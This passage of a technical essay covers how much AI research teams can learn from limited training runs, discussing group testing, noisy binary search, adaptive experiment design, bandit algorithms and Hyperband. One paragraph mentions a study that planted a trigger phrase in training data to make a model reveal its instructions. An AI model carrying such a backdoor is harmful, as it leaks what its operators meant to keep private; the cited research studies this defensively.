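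Larger, overlapping pools reduce this to ten runs, the fewest that the counting bound allows. The team can fix all ten pools in advance. It numbers the candidates from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. The first pool contains the 512 candidates whose first digit is 1, the second contains the 512 whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each winning run gives a 1 and each losing run a 0, so the results in order give the helpful candidate's number in binary. If that candidate is 613, which is 1001100101 in binary, runs 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 win and the rest lose.

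This plan is fragile when results are noisy, because a single wrong result leads to the wrong candidate. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. The team could repeat each pool nine times and take the majority result, which would identify the right candidate 99% of the time but use 90 runs. Error-correcting codes need fewer runs because they make the pools overlap so that the results can be checked against one another. One standard code uses 63 pools and identifies the right candidate even if any 13 results are wrong. At this error rate, 13 or fewer are wrong more than 99% of the time.

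The smallest fixed plan for 99% reliability therefore needs between 19 and 63 runs, or about 40 by a common approximation from coding theory. The minimum from Fano's inequality is hard to reach for a list this short, but the best pools come much closer to it as lists get longer, provided helpful changes are rare.

### Several helpful changes, harmful ones and interactions

Pooling saves less when more candidates help. If exactly two of the 1,024 changes help, and either is enough for a win, the entropy is about 19 bits and the team needs at least 19 noise-free runs. For ten helpful changes the minimum is 79, and for a hundred it is about 470, almost half the number needed to test every candidate separately. Aldridge and colleagues report that once more than about 38% of items are positive, no plan for identifying all of them, adaptive or not, beats testing each item individually.

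Harmful changes are a greater problem. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines an inhibitor as an item that makes every pool containing it test negative. Suppose ten of the 1,024 changes each do enough damage to hide the benefit of the helpful one. A random pool of 512 avoids all ten only about once in a thousand tries, so nearly every run loses and the team learns almost nothing from it. The team does better with random pools of about 93, which win about once in 28 runs. A win shows that the pool contains the helpful change and no harmful one, so the team can then find the helpful change in about seven more runs by repeatedly halving the pool. The total is about 35 runs, compared with 10 when no changes are harmful. With a hundred harmful changes, the best random pools have only about ten members, and the total rises to more than 260 runs.

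The number of tests needed can grow even faster. In *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014) study pools fixed in advance. When inhibitors far outnumber the items sought, their method needs a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of inhibitors, which they show is close to the best possible for the problem they study.

Small side effects can also hide a helpful change in a large pool. Suppose each "useless" change shifts the score up or down at random, typically by 5% of the helpful change's benefit. The combined shift is typically 113% of that benefit with 512 such changes, but only 20% with 16. Repeating the run with new seeds doesn't help, because the same changes cause the same shifts each time.

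Interactions can make pooling more valuable. In the ball bearing example, two changes together did far more than either alone. If a win requires both members of an unknown pair, trying the pairs one by one would take about 262,000 runs on average. An ideal series of pools could find the pair in about 19 runs. The best first pool contains 724 of the 1,024 candidates, which is larger than before because it needs a 50% chance of including both changes.

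### Very large hypothesis spaces

If each run can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, rather than in proportion to it as when each run can test only one.

| Hypotheses | Halving, no noise | Halving, 10% of results wrong (minimum) | One at a time, no noise (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 19 | 512 |
| About 1 million | 20 | 38 | 524,000 |
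| About 1 billion | 30 | 57 | 537 million |

The size of a hypothesis space is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to search. A team may fail with a few thousand possibilities if it has to test each one separately, but it can handle a billion if it can find experiments that each rule out a large share of them. Much of the skill in research lies in finding such experiments.

Once a team can divide the list of candidates, splitting it exactly in half saves few additional runs. A team that always tests a quarter of the remaining candidates, instead of half, still gets 0.81 bits per noise-free run. It finds the helpful change in about 12 runs instead of 10, so better experiment choice could save it at most two runs.

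Good judgment about which candidates are promising also saves more runs when the team can't test candidates in pools. Suppose a researcher picks out 16 of the 1,024 changes and is right to be 90% sure that the helpful one is among them. The entropy falls from 10 bits to 5.1. With the best pools, the average number of runs falls from ten to between five and six. If the team has to test candidates one at a time, starting with the 16 favorites, the average falls from 512 runs to 60.

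### A run returns more than one number

The counts so far are for runs whose outcome is a verdict or a single score. Real training runs produce much more data, including the model's prediction error, or loss, at every step, its loss on each example, and its internal activations. At 32 bits per value, the training loss alone takes up 3.2 million bits in a run of 100,000 steps, while the team in the example needs only 10 bits.

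The strongest case for how much a mind could learn from limited data is a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Rational Animations adapted it into the film *That Alien Message* (2024). In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second, which gives humanity about four million bits after a month and a half. The people are much cleverer than today's and have ten years to study each such message. They work out the geometry of the senders' universe and much of its physics from the first few.

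Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but argues that this limit is far above anything scientists achieve. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies that more data helps only if it bears on the question. A 400-megapixel camera reveals no more than a cheap one if the lens cap is on. Successive frames of a falling apple are repetitive, so the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty. The frames also barely depend on the law of gravity in question. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a meter apart would move each about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds, and a slight draft would move them much further. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built balance, shielded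 from the wind, to measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory.

Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would have general relativity in mind as a possibility, which is a weaker claim than the one titotal attacks. The equations are short, so a mind that lists simple theories might well imagine them, but the frames would give it hardly any reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. Knowing which theory was right would remove almost none of the entropy of the webcam's record, so the record carries almost no information about which one is right.

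Training records have the same problem to a lesser degree. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained an open language model after changing 1.8% of its training data, and kept the rest in the original order. The loss curves of the original and retrained models rose and fell together, because most of the short-term variation came from which examples appeared at each step. Someone who saw only one curve would learn mainly about the order of the data. Subtracting one curve from the other removes much of that variation and makes the effect of the changes easier to see.

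Readings from the same run also share some of their noise. Suppose a fraction r of the noise variance is shared by all the readings and the rest is independent. Averaging k readings reduces the variance from N to N × (r + (1 − r)/k), which never falls below r × N. If S equals N and half the noise is shared, one reading carries up to 0.50 bits, and a million carry no more than 0.79. If only 1% is shared, a million readings can carry up to 3.3 bits.

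A run can reveal much more when researchers use different parts of its record to answer different questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten experiments in one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of the data in total. In one, they added facts about invented people and things and then quizzed the model on them. In another, they planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its instructions. Each experiment had its own measurement, so a failure in one didn't hide a success in another, as it would if a single measurement covered all ten. They reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, and the model's accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, at 55.2% compared with 55.5% for the original.

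To check whether the experiments affected one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained copy of the original model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of the others. They repeated this for each experiment and found no significant effects. The same check did detect links between standard benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. Brief training may miss interactions that build up over a full run, although the successful replications suggest these were small. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against combining experiments that target similar behavior or alter much of the data. A new optimizer or architecture affects everything the model learns, so ten such changes could not be tested in one run this way.

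How much the ceiling matters therefore depends on the question. If each hypothesis would produce a distinct, clear pattern somewhere in the record, one run may be enough, and a ceiling of millions of bits is too high to matter. The team is then limited by how well it can predict and recognize those patterns, and a better researcher could gain a great deal. If the question is whether a change slightly improves a large model's final score, the ceiling for a single noisy number is much closer to what the run can actually reveal. Loss curves and activations help only to the extent that they predict that score.

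### The energy needed to learn a bit

Physics sets a ceiling of the same form. Rao (2025), in *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation*, models a laboratory that measures something, updates its beliefs, and erases the record so that it can reuse the memory. Measuring and erasing both require a minimum amount of energy, which leads to:

information learned ≤ the smaller of H and W/(k_B T) − (total entropy of the recorded results)

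W is the available energy, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The formula measures information in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. When energy is scarce, the laboratory is budget-limited, so more energy lets it learn more. With plenty of energy it is prior-limited, because it has already learned everything it could about the question.

The energy minimum is far too small to matter for AI research. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Learning the 10 bits in the noise-free example and erasing the ten results would take about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. One H100 chip running at full power for an hour uses about 2.5 million joules, more than 10²⁵ times as much. Rao's minimum covers measuring the result and erasing the record, but not the computation that produces the result. Training a model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, and chips use far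 more energy on each one than physics requires.

Rao's two regimes are more useful when the budget is measured in runs. With five noise-free runs, the team with 1,024 candidates is budget-limited and could learn twice as much from ten. After ten well-chosen runs, it is prior-limited and would learn nothing from an eleventh.

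## What is gained by choosing each experiment after seeing the last

Choosing each experiment after seeing the last can't increase the most a team could learn from a series of runs, but it can bring the team closer to that limit. With pooled tests and no noise, it gains nothing, because ten pools fixed in advance are enough to find the one helpful change among 1,024. In other problems, it cuts the number of runs a hundredfold. How much it helps depends on which experiments the team can run.

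### Finding the point where training fails

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes a model's weights, and training breaks down if the rate is too high. Suppose a team has 1,024 learning rates in increasing order, knows that the highest one fails, and wants to find the lowest one that fails. There are 1,024 possible answers, so the entropy is again 10 bits. Without noise, a run that fails shows that the answer is at or below the rate tested, and a run that works shows that it is above.

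Bisection always tests the middle of the remaining range. Each run halves the list of possible answers, so the team finishes in ten runs, but every run has to wait for the one before. A team that must launch all its runs at once needs 1,023. If it left out rate 300, for example, it could not tell whether failure starts at 300 or 301.

The team can also compromise between these extremes by using two rounds. It first tests 31 evenly spaced rates, which divide the list into 32 blocks of 32, and then tests 31 rates inside the right block. In general, r rounds of k runs each can distinguish (k + 1)^r answers.

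| Rounds | Runs per round | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 or 10 | 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Fixed plans do badly here because one result makes many others predictable. If rate 512 fails, every higher rate will fail too, so about half the runs in a fixed plan are wasted. Pools fixed in advance avoid this waste because each one splits every group the others leave. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove that a fixed order of runs still does badly when the team may stop as soon as it knows the answer. With n ordered settings, the best fixed order takes at least n/8 runs on average, while bisection takes about log₂ n. Doubling n doubles this minimum but adds only one run to bisection.

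Laboratories that can run many experiments in parallel but wait a long time for each face the trade-off in the table. If a run takes a week, bisection takes ten weeks. Running three at a time cuts that to five weeks and adds only five runs, but going from two weeks to one adds 961. Eve, a robot that King describes as Adam's successor, works in such rounds, using the results of one set of drug-screening experiments to choose the next.

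A faster researcher can shorten only the time between rounds. If training takes six days and a person then needs a day to interpret the results and set up the next round, an AI system that did this work instantly would reduce the cycle from seven days to six.

### Unrelated candidates tested one at a time

Reacting to each result helps little if the 1,024 candidates are unrelated changes, exactly one of them helps, and each run can test only one. When a candidate fails, the others all become more probable by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change and the team has no reason to change its planned order. The team can stop once it finds the helpful change, but reacting doesn't help it find that change sooner. This is true even if some candidates look more promising at the start, because the team can plan from the outset to test them from most to least promising.

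Parallel runs waste very little in this case. A team that tests 32 candidates at a time needs at most 32 rounds, and it does at most 31 more runs than a team testing them one at a time in the same order. But if similar candidates tend to succeed or fail together, as several variants of one optimizer might, each result changes the odds for the others, and choosing each run based on earlier results becomes useful again. Earlier results also matter when runs are noisy, because the team must decide which candidates to repeat. The next section covers that problem.

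Some problems fall between these cases. Golovin and Krause discuss placing sensors to cover an area when each sensor may independently turn out to be broken. A planner who sees which sensors work before placing the next one can cover the gaps left by broken ones. But on average the best fixed placement achieves at least 63% of the coverage of the best adaptive plan, so adapting can increase average coverage by at most 58%.

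### Bisection with noisy results

A single wrong result leads ordinary bisection to the wrong answer, as it does with the ten fixed pools. If 10% of results are wrong, making bisection 99% reliable by simple repetition also takes 90 runs.

A better method keeps a probability for every possible answer and always tests the median, the point with half the probability on each side. Suppose the first run, at rate 512, fails. The probability that the answer is 512 or lower rises from 50% to 90%, and the new median is near rate 284, so the team tests there next instead of at 256. If the first result was wrong, later results will shift the probability back above 512, so the mistake adds a few runs instead of ruining the search. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces the method to Horstein, who was studying how to send a number over a noisy line, and cites a later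 proof that testing the median minimizes the remaining entropy.

In 1974 Burnashev and Zigangirov proved how few runs a version of this method needs. They assumed that all n answers start out equally likely and that each result is wrong with the same known probability p, independently of the others. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives their result for a final error probability of δ:

average number of runs ≤ [log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)] / (1 − h(p))

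For 1,024 learning rates, 10% wrong results and a 1% chance of a wrong final answer, the limit is (10 + 6.6 + 3.2) / 0.531, or about 37 runs, where 0.531 is the capacity of one run. That is less than half of the 90 runs needed with simple repetition, and about twice the minimum of 19 from Fano's inequality. On longer lists, the first term, log₂ n, outweighs the other two, so the method gets proportionally closer to that minimum.

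Real training is unlikely to have the same error rate everywhere. Nearly every run fails far above the boundary, but just above it perhaps 55% fail, with the seed determining which ones. Karp and Kleinberg addressed this case in 2007, assuming only that the probability of failure never falls as the setting rises. The aim is to find a place where that probability passes within ε of a target, such as 50%. They proved that, for a fixed target and reliability, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to log n / ε², and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

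Constant factors matter a great deal when each run is expensive. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that Karp and Kleinberg's procedures would need more runs than simply bisecting and repeating each test, on a list of any practical length. Their improved method needs about 2τ(1 − τ) × ln n / ε² runs, plus smaller terms, for n settings, a target of τ and a tolerance of ε. For 1,024 settings, a target of 50% and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, that is about 350 runs. In their simulations with the same tolerance, the method beat bisection with repeated tests on lists of 1,000 settings or more, but even with a billion settings it reduced the number of runs by a factor of only 2.3. A team that already bisects and repeats its tests therefore has little to gain here from a cleverer search.

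### How the noise changes the gain

In machine learning, choosing which examples to label after seeing earlier labels is called active learning. Here the examples are learning rates and the labels are "works" and "fails". According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), some earlier methods reduced the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor when the labels were noisy. Castro and Nowak showed in 2008 that the advantage can keep growing with the number of labels if the learner is looking for a threshold and knows how the noise behaves near it.

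The gain depends on how abruptly the labels change. Suppose the probability of failure rises steadily through 50% at the boundary. At a small distance d from the boundary, it differs from 50% by an amount proportional to d, so detecting the difference takes a number of runs proportional to 1/d². An adaptive team can do most of its runs that close to the boundary. If a team instead spreads its runs evenly in advance, only a fraction proportional to d fall that close, so it needs a total proportional to 1/d³. Locating the boundary ten times more precisely therefore takes 100 times as many runs with an adaptive design and 1,000 times as many with a fixed one.

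If the probability of failure jumps at the boundary, say from 10% to 90%, the adaptive team's error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, n, while the other team's shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. If the probability stays close to 50% over a wide range, the advantage almost disappears. An active learner should also stop sampling regions where two labels are about equally good, but *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) finds that it can't identify those regions efficiently. Under some conditions this removes the improvement in the rate, although the learner may still need fewer samples by a constant factor.

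Weak effects can also cancel most of the benefit. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) considers n unknown quantities, at most k of them nonzero, where k is less than half of n. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of all the quantities plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The experimenter may choose the weights after seeing earlier results, but the squares of the weights in each measurement must sum to at most 1. An adaptive plan that quickly found the nonzero quantities and then concentrated on measuring them would reduce the average error by a factor of about n/k, but most of this gain can be lost when the nonzero quantities are small.

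"On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing" proves that choosing each measurement after seeing the last cannot, in general, greatly reduce the worst-case error. The setting is estimating n quantities, of which only k are nonzero, from m weighted sums with noise variance σ². Every adaptive plan has a worst case in which the mean squared error per quantity is at least (k/m) × σ²/33. Given enough measurements, random weights fixed in advance come within a factor of a constant times log n of that limit, so adapting can improve the worst case by at most that factor. In the hardest cases, the nonzero quantities are so weak that the experimenter uses all the measurements just to find them.

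Adaptive methods help more when effects are strong. In a simulation with 128 measurements of 512 quantities, only one of them nonzero, the adaptive methods did about as well as the fixed one in the worst case. Once the nonzero value passed a threshold, their error fell rapidly toward the level possible when its position is known from the start.

The theorem depends on the limit on the weights. Spreading a measurement evenly over 512 quantities reduces each one's weight to about 1/23. A training run that switches on 512 changes at full strength doesn't dilute them, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Dividing a fixed amount of training data among many sources is closer to the theorem's setting, because more of one source means less of the others.

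### Looking only one run ahead

An adaptive plan must specify the next experiment for every result the team might see. Ten experiments that each either succeed or fail, with a budget of four runs, allow about 19 trillion such plans. In 1976 Hyafil and Rivest proved that finding the plan with the fewest tests on average is NP-complete. So no algorithm can solve all large cases in a reasonable time unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

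Most practical methods are greedy, meaning they pick the experiment with the highest immediate gain, such as the run with the highest EIG. Golovin and Krause prove that a greedy plan with k experiments achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best possible plan of the same length if two conditions hold. The first is that an experiment never reduces the expected value of what the team has. The second, a diminishing-returns condition they call adaptive submodularity, is that the value an experiment is expected to add never rises as other results come in.

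The proof compares the greedy plan with the best plan at each step. Adding the best plan's k experiments to the greedy plan would close the gap in value between the two plans. With diminishing returns, at least one of those experiments must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always less than 37%.

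This result limits what better planning can gain. Given the same list of experiments and the same beliefs, even a perfect planner can get at most 1.58 times the value that greedy choice gets. A greedy planner with twice as many runs is guaranteed at least 86% of the value that the perfect planner gets with the original number. The team can also calculate a limit for its own case, since k more experiments can add no more than the sum of the k largest immediate gains available. When Golovin and Krause tested this limit on networks of temperature and traffic sensors, it was tighter than the general guarantee.

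The guarantee is much weaker if the aim is to identify the right hypothesis in as few runs as possible. Without noise, and with N equally likely hypotheses, greedy choice is proven to need, on average, at most (ln N + 1)² times as many runs as the best plan. For 1,024 hypotheses, that is a factor of 63. Greedy choice can do far better than this. For the ordered learning rates, it is the same as bisection, which is optimal.

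Diminishing returns don't hold when experiments are more useful together than separately. A score from a new recipe may mean little until the team has also run the old recipe on the same benchmark. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems in which groups of results together encode where the treasure is. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best plan's in such problems. A smarter planner would face the same limit unless it knew something about how the results encode the location.

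### Experiments that make other experiments possible

Some research work, such as building a new evaluation or a data pipeline, provides no information about which recipe is best but may make a decisive experiment possible later. A greedy rule that scores work by its immediate information gain gives it a zero, and so ranks it below any measurement that reveals something, however little.

In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) show that looking only a fixed number of steps ahead can make experimentation far more expensive than necessary. In their basic problem, an experimenter has to answer a yes-or-no question using a cheap test that is right slightly more than half the time. A perfect test becomes available only after the experimenter has built a series of tools, each of which requires the one before. For any fixed number of look-ahead steps and any chosen multiple, they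 prove that there is a problem of this kind in which a planner that scores only the information available within those steps spends that multiple of the lowest possible cost. The planner gives no value to building the first tool because the perfect test is more steps away than it looks ahead.

If the cheap test is right 51% of the time, for example, reaching 99% confidence takes about 5,600 tests on average. If each test costs 1 and two tools cost 3 each, the alternative is to spend 7 and know the answer for certain.

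Hassoon and Dredze's planner, CG-Plan, estimates the cost of reaching the goal instead of the information from the next step. It adds the cost of the tools still needed to the estimated cost of the measurements that would follow, and compares the total with the cost of measuring without those tools. They tested it on simulated logic circuits in which ordinary measurements gave only a weak signal about the part the experimenter needed to measure. Measuring that part properly required two tools, at a cost of 3 each, from a budget of 30. CG-Plan found the right answer in all 100 circuits at an average cost of 9.2. Greedy EIG built no tools, spent its whole budget on weak measurements and did not reach the required confidence in any circuit.

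A planner that looked H steps ahead solved the problem when it needed fewer than H tools and failed otherwise. Choosing at random 10% of the time was a poor substitute. Even with a budget of 300, it used 11 to 19 times as much budget as CG-Plan when the trace was strong enough to use, and it always failed when the trace was weaker.

Planning further ahead takes more computation. With 11 possible actions, an exhaustive search examined 135 possibilities per decision when looking two steps ahead and 18,661 when looking four. Sampling possible futures at random worked with 300 simulations per decision for two tools and 3,000 for five. These searches take tiny amounts of computation compared with a large training run, so a team that knows what each tool would make possible can easily plan this way. But both CG-Plan and the sampling method were given that knowledge at the start, and in research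 it is often the hardest part to get.

The theorem's unlimited advantage is relative to a rigid rule that few competent researchers follow, since people build tools all the time. When ordinary measurements were informative enough, greedy EIG also succeeded, at a cost of about 3, and CG-Plan used those measurements directly too. Hassoon and Dredze designed the problems to demonstrate the effect and make no claim about how common it is in real science. Still, the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to such work, so a researcher better at recognizing which tools are worth building could gain far more than a factor of 1.58.

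### How few rounds are enough

A team that can't react after every run may still have a few chances to react. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) study this situation for a bandit problem with two options. They divide a known total of T trials into batches and see the results of each batch only when it ends. They measure regret, the total shortfall compared with using the better option every time.

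With no limit on the number of batches, worst-case regret grows in proportion to √T. With M batches, the best achievable regret grows roughly as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). The table shows the results for a million trials, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
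| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| No limit | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few chances to react to results. The method tries both options equally often in each batch and commits to one as soon as it is clearly ahead. If neither is clearly ahead by the final batch, it picks the one with the better average. The batches must grow in size so that a large difference shows up after few trials, while a small one gets the many trials it needs. Equal-sized batches do much worse when there are only a few, because the first one uses a large share of the trials.

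In simulations with normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, Perchet and colleagues' method did better with five batches than a standard bandit algorithm did with about 50. The standard algorithm usually did better in the other simulations, but it can be impractical because it uses so many batches. For a medical trial that has to wait six months for each result, they calculate that their method would take 1.5 years, while the standard algorithm could need 56 batches and take 28 years.

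*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends these results to any number of options. The number of batches needed to match the best worst-case regret grows very slowly, as log log T. Taking full advantage of large gaps between the options requires more batches, roughly in proportion to log T. The paper also proves that choosing the size of each batch after seeing earlier results improves the regret by no more than logarithmic factors. A team can therefore fix its schedule of rounds in advance and lose little, as long as it uses the results of each round to decide what to run in the next.

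## Finding the best of many candidates when every measurement is noisy

A team that can test only one candidate per run, with noisy results, has to decide which candidates to run again and when to stop. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of the slot machines in a bandit problem. There are K candidates with unknown true scores. Each run returns the candidate's true score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A candidate's gap, Δ, is the difference between the best true score and its own. The team wants to identify the best candidate in as few runs as possible, with at most a probability δ of being wrong.

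### Telling two candidates apart

Suppose two candidates get n runs each and the team picks the one with the higher average. The noise in each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the noise in the difference has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The team picks the wrong candidate if this noise outweighs the gap. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so keeping the error to 5% requires Δ ≥ 1.645 × σ√(2/n), or:

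n ≥ 2 × 1.645² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 5.4 × (σ/Δ)²

If the gap equals the noise, the team needs 6 runs of each candidate. It needs 22 of each if the gap is half the noise, 87 if it is a quarter, and 542 if it is a tenth. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, while reducing the chance of error from 5% to 1% only doubles it. Halving the noise makes up for halving the gap, so reducing the noise can help more than any scheme for choosing runs. A later section covers how noisy training is in practice.

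### The fewest runs any strategy can use

With more than two candidates, a clever strategy can spend fewer runs on those that are plainly behind. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved a limit on how much this can save. It applies to every strategy that keeps the error at or below δ whatever the true scores are. The proof uses a change of measure, which means comparing how probable the same results would be under different true scores. For an error of 5%, it goes as follows:

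1. Suppose candidate A is really the best. Imagine a second situation in which the true scores are slightly different and a rival, B, is just ahead of A.
2. The strategy must name A at least 95% of the time in the real situation and at most 5% of the time in the imaginary one. Its answer depends only on the results of its runs, so those results must differ enough between the two situations.
3. If a candidate's score differs by m between the two situations, each run of it provides m²/(2σ²) units of evidence on average about which situation is real. Runs of a candidate whose score is the same in both provide none.
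4. Changing the probability of answering "A" from 95% to 5% takes at least 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65 units.
5. The imaginary situation that is hardest to detect lowers A's score and raises B's until they meet, with the larger change to whichever has had fewer runs. If A and B get N_A and N_B runs on average, the requirement becomes:

N_A × N_B / (N_A + N_B) × Δ² / (2σ²) ≥ 2.65

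This must hold for every rival at once, and the bound is the smallest total number of runs that satisfies all these conditions. If all the rivals have the same gap, it works out to:

average number of runs ≥ 2.65 × 2(σ/Δ)² × (1 + √(K − 1))²

With 100 candidates, and all 99 rivals one σ behind the best, the bound is 2.65 × 2 × (1 + √99)², or about 635 runs. The ideal split gives about 58 runs to the best candidate and 5.8 to each rival. The best one gets more because it takes part in every comparison. With 1,024 candidates, the bound rises to about 5,770 runs.

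If the team instead runs every candidate equally often, the same condition requires at least 10.6 runs of each, or 1,060 in total. Ideal allocation reduces this minimum by only 40%. When all the gaps are equal, it can't reduce the minimum by more than half, however many candidates there are. A plan that also fixes the number of runs in advance can't stop early when the answer is already clear, so it needs 19 runs per candidate, or 1,900 in total, for the best one to come out on top 95% of the time. Compared with this plan, the ideal strategy reduces the number of runs by at most a factor of three.

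The gain is larger when the gaps are uneven. Suppose one rival is half a σ behind the best candidate and the other 98 are two σ behind. The ideal split gives 43 or 44 runs to the best candidate, about 41 to the close rival, and an average of 1.4 to each of the other 98.

| Rivals of the best candidate | Minimum for any strategy | Minimum with equal allocation | Equal allocation fixed in advance, gaps known |
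|---|---|---|---|
| 99 are one σ behind | 635 | 1,060 | 1,900 |
| One is half a σ behind, 98 are two σ behind | 219 | 4,240 | 2,200 |

In the second case, good allocation can save a factor of 10 to 19, almost all of it from quickly dropping candidates that are far behind. Dropping them takes no special insight, and simple algorithms do it too.

Only the last column assumes that the team knows the gaps in advance. Knowing them can matter as much as how the runs are allocated. With two candidates and a gap of one σ, the bound is 21 runs, compared with 12 in the earlier calculation. The bound is higher because a strategy that must also be right when the gap is much smaller needs more runs before a lead is reliable. An experimenter who knows roughly how large the differences are likely to be can therefore stop sooner.

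### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann also give an algorithm, Track-and-Stop, whose average number of runs gets proportionally closer to the bound as the permitted error shrinks. After every run, it does the following:

1. Calculate each candidate's average score so far.
2. Work out the ideal split of runs as if those averages were the true scores.
3. Run the candidate that is furthest below its ideal share, unless some candidate has had very few runs, in which case run that one.
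4. Calculate the evidence that the leader beats each rival, using the left side of the inequality above with the measured averages. Stop when even the weakest of these comparisons passes a threshold, and name the leader.

Without the exception in step 3, a good candidate with an unlucky first result might never get another run. The threshold in step 4 rises slowly with the number of runs, because a team that checks for a winner after every run has many chances to be misled.

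Garivier and Kaufmann compared Track-and-Stop with racing, an older method that runs every surviving candidate once per round and drops those that are clearly behind. In one simulation, four candidates succeeded 50%, 45%, 43% and 40% of the time, and the permitted chance of picking the wrong candidate was 10%. Track-and-Stop needed 3,968 runs on average and racing needed 9,590. Racing needed only 4,516 when it used a stopping test like Track-and-Stop's, so most of the improvement came from the test rather than the choice of runs. The choice of runs mattered more in a second simulation, where one candidate was well ahead of four similar ones. Racing with the new test needed 3,078 runs there, and Track-and-Stop needed 1,370.

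The bound for the first simulation is about 1,740 runs, so even an algorithm that is optimal in theory used more than twice the minimum at this error level. Most research teams have a fixed number of runs rather than a fixed error level. *Open Problem* (2023) describes finding the best possible strategy for that case as an unsolved problem.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar popularized in 2016, is a simple method for a fixed budget. It runs every candidate a little, drops the worst, and repeats with more runs for each survivor. In the example with 99 rivals one σ behind, a team could run all 100 candidates five times, keep the 50 with the best averages, run those five more times, keep 25, and continue with 12 and then 6 before picking the winner. That takes 5 × (100 + 50 + 25 + 12 + 6) = 965 runs, about half the 1,900 of the equal plan.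 The team has to look at the results only five times, and it picks the wrong candidate less than 4% of the time.

In AI research, the method more often divides up training time. Every candidate trains briefly, and only the most promising ones train for longer. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example that starts with 81 candidates and keeps the best third each time. If one unit is 1/81 of a full training run, the schedule is:

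| Round | Candidates | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole schedule takes 405 units, the same as five full runs, while training all 81 candidates fully would take 6,561. If each round continues from the models saved in the previous round, the total falls to 297. But these savings depend on early results predicting final ones. A candidate with a low learning rate, for example, can perform poorly early in training and well by the end, and this schedule would probably drop it in the first round.

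Hyperband hedges against this by running several versions of successive halving, called brackets, which differ in how early they start dropping candidates. With the same settings, the first bracket starts with 81 candidates at 1 unit each, and the others start with 34 at 3 units, 15 at 9, 8 at 27, and 5 at the full 81. A slow starter has a better chance in the later brackets. *DEHB* (2021) notes that Hyperband is provably at most a constant factor slower than random search. But Hyperband picks its candidates at random, without using earlier results to choose new ones.

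### Candidates that resemble one another

The bounds so far assume that running one candidate gives no information about the others. If the candidates share some structure, the number of runs needed can depend on the complexity of that structure instead of the number of candidates.

In a linear bandit, each candidate's score is a sum of contributions from d features. Suppose a recipe involves ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a new optimizer or a new data filter, giving 1,024 possible recipes. Suppose also that the choices don't interact and that each one changes the score by at least σ. A team can then find the best recipe at least 95% of the time with 28 runs. Each choice is on in half of the runs, and the choices vary independently of one another. The team can therefore use the same 28 runs to test all ten choices, comparing the 14 runs with a choice on to the 14 with it off.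 A team that treated the recipes as unrelated would have to run nearly every one at least once, because any untested recipe might be the best. This advantage disappears if the choices interact strongly, as they did in the ball bearing trial.

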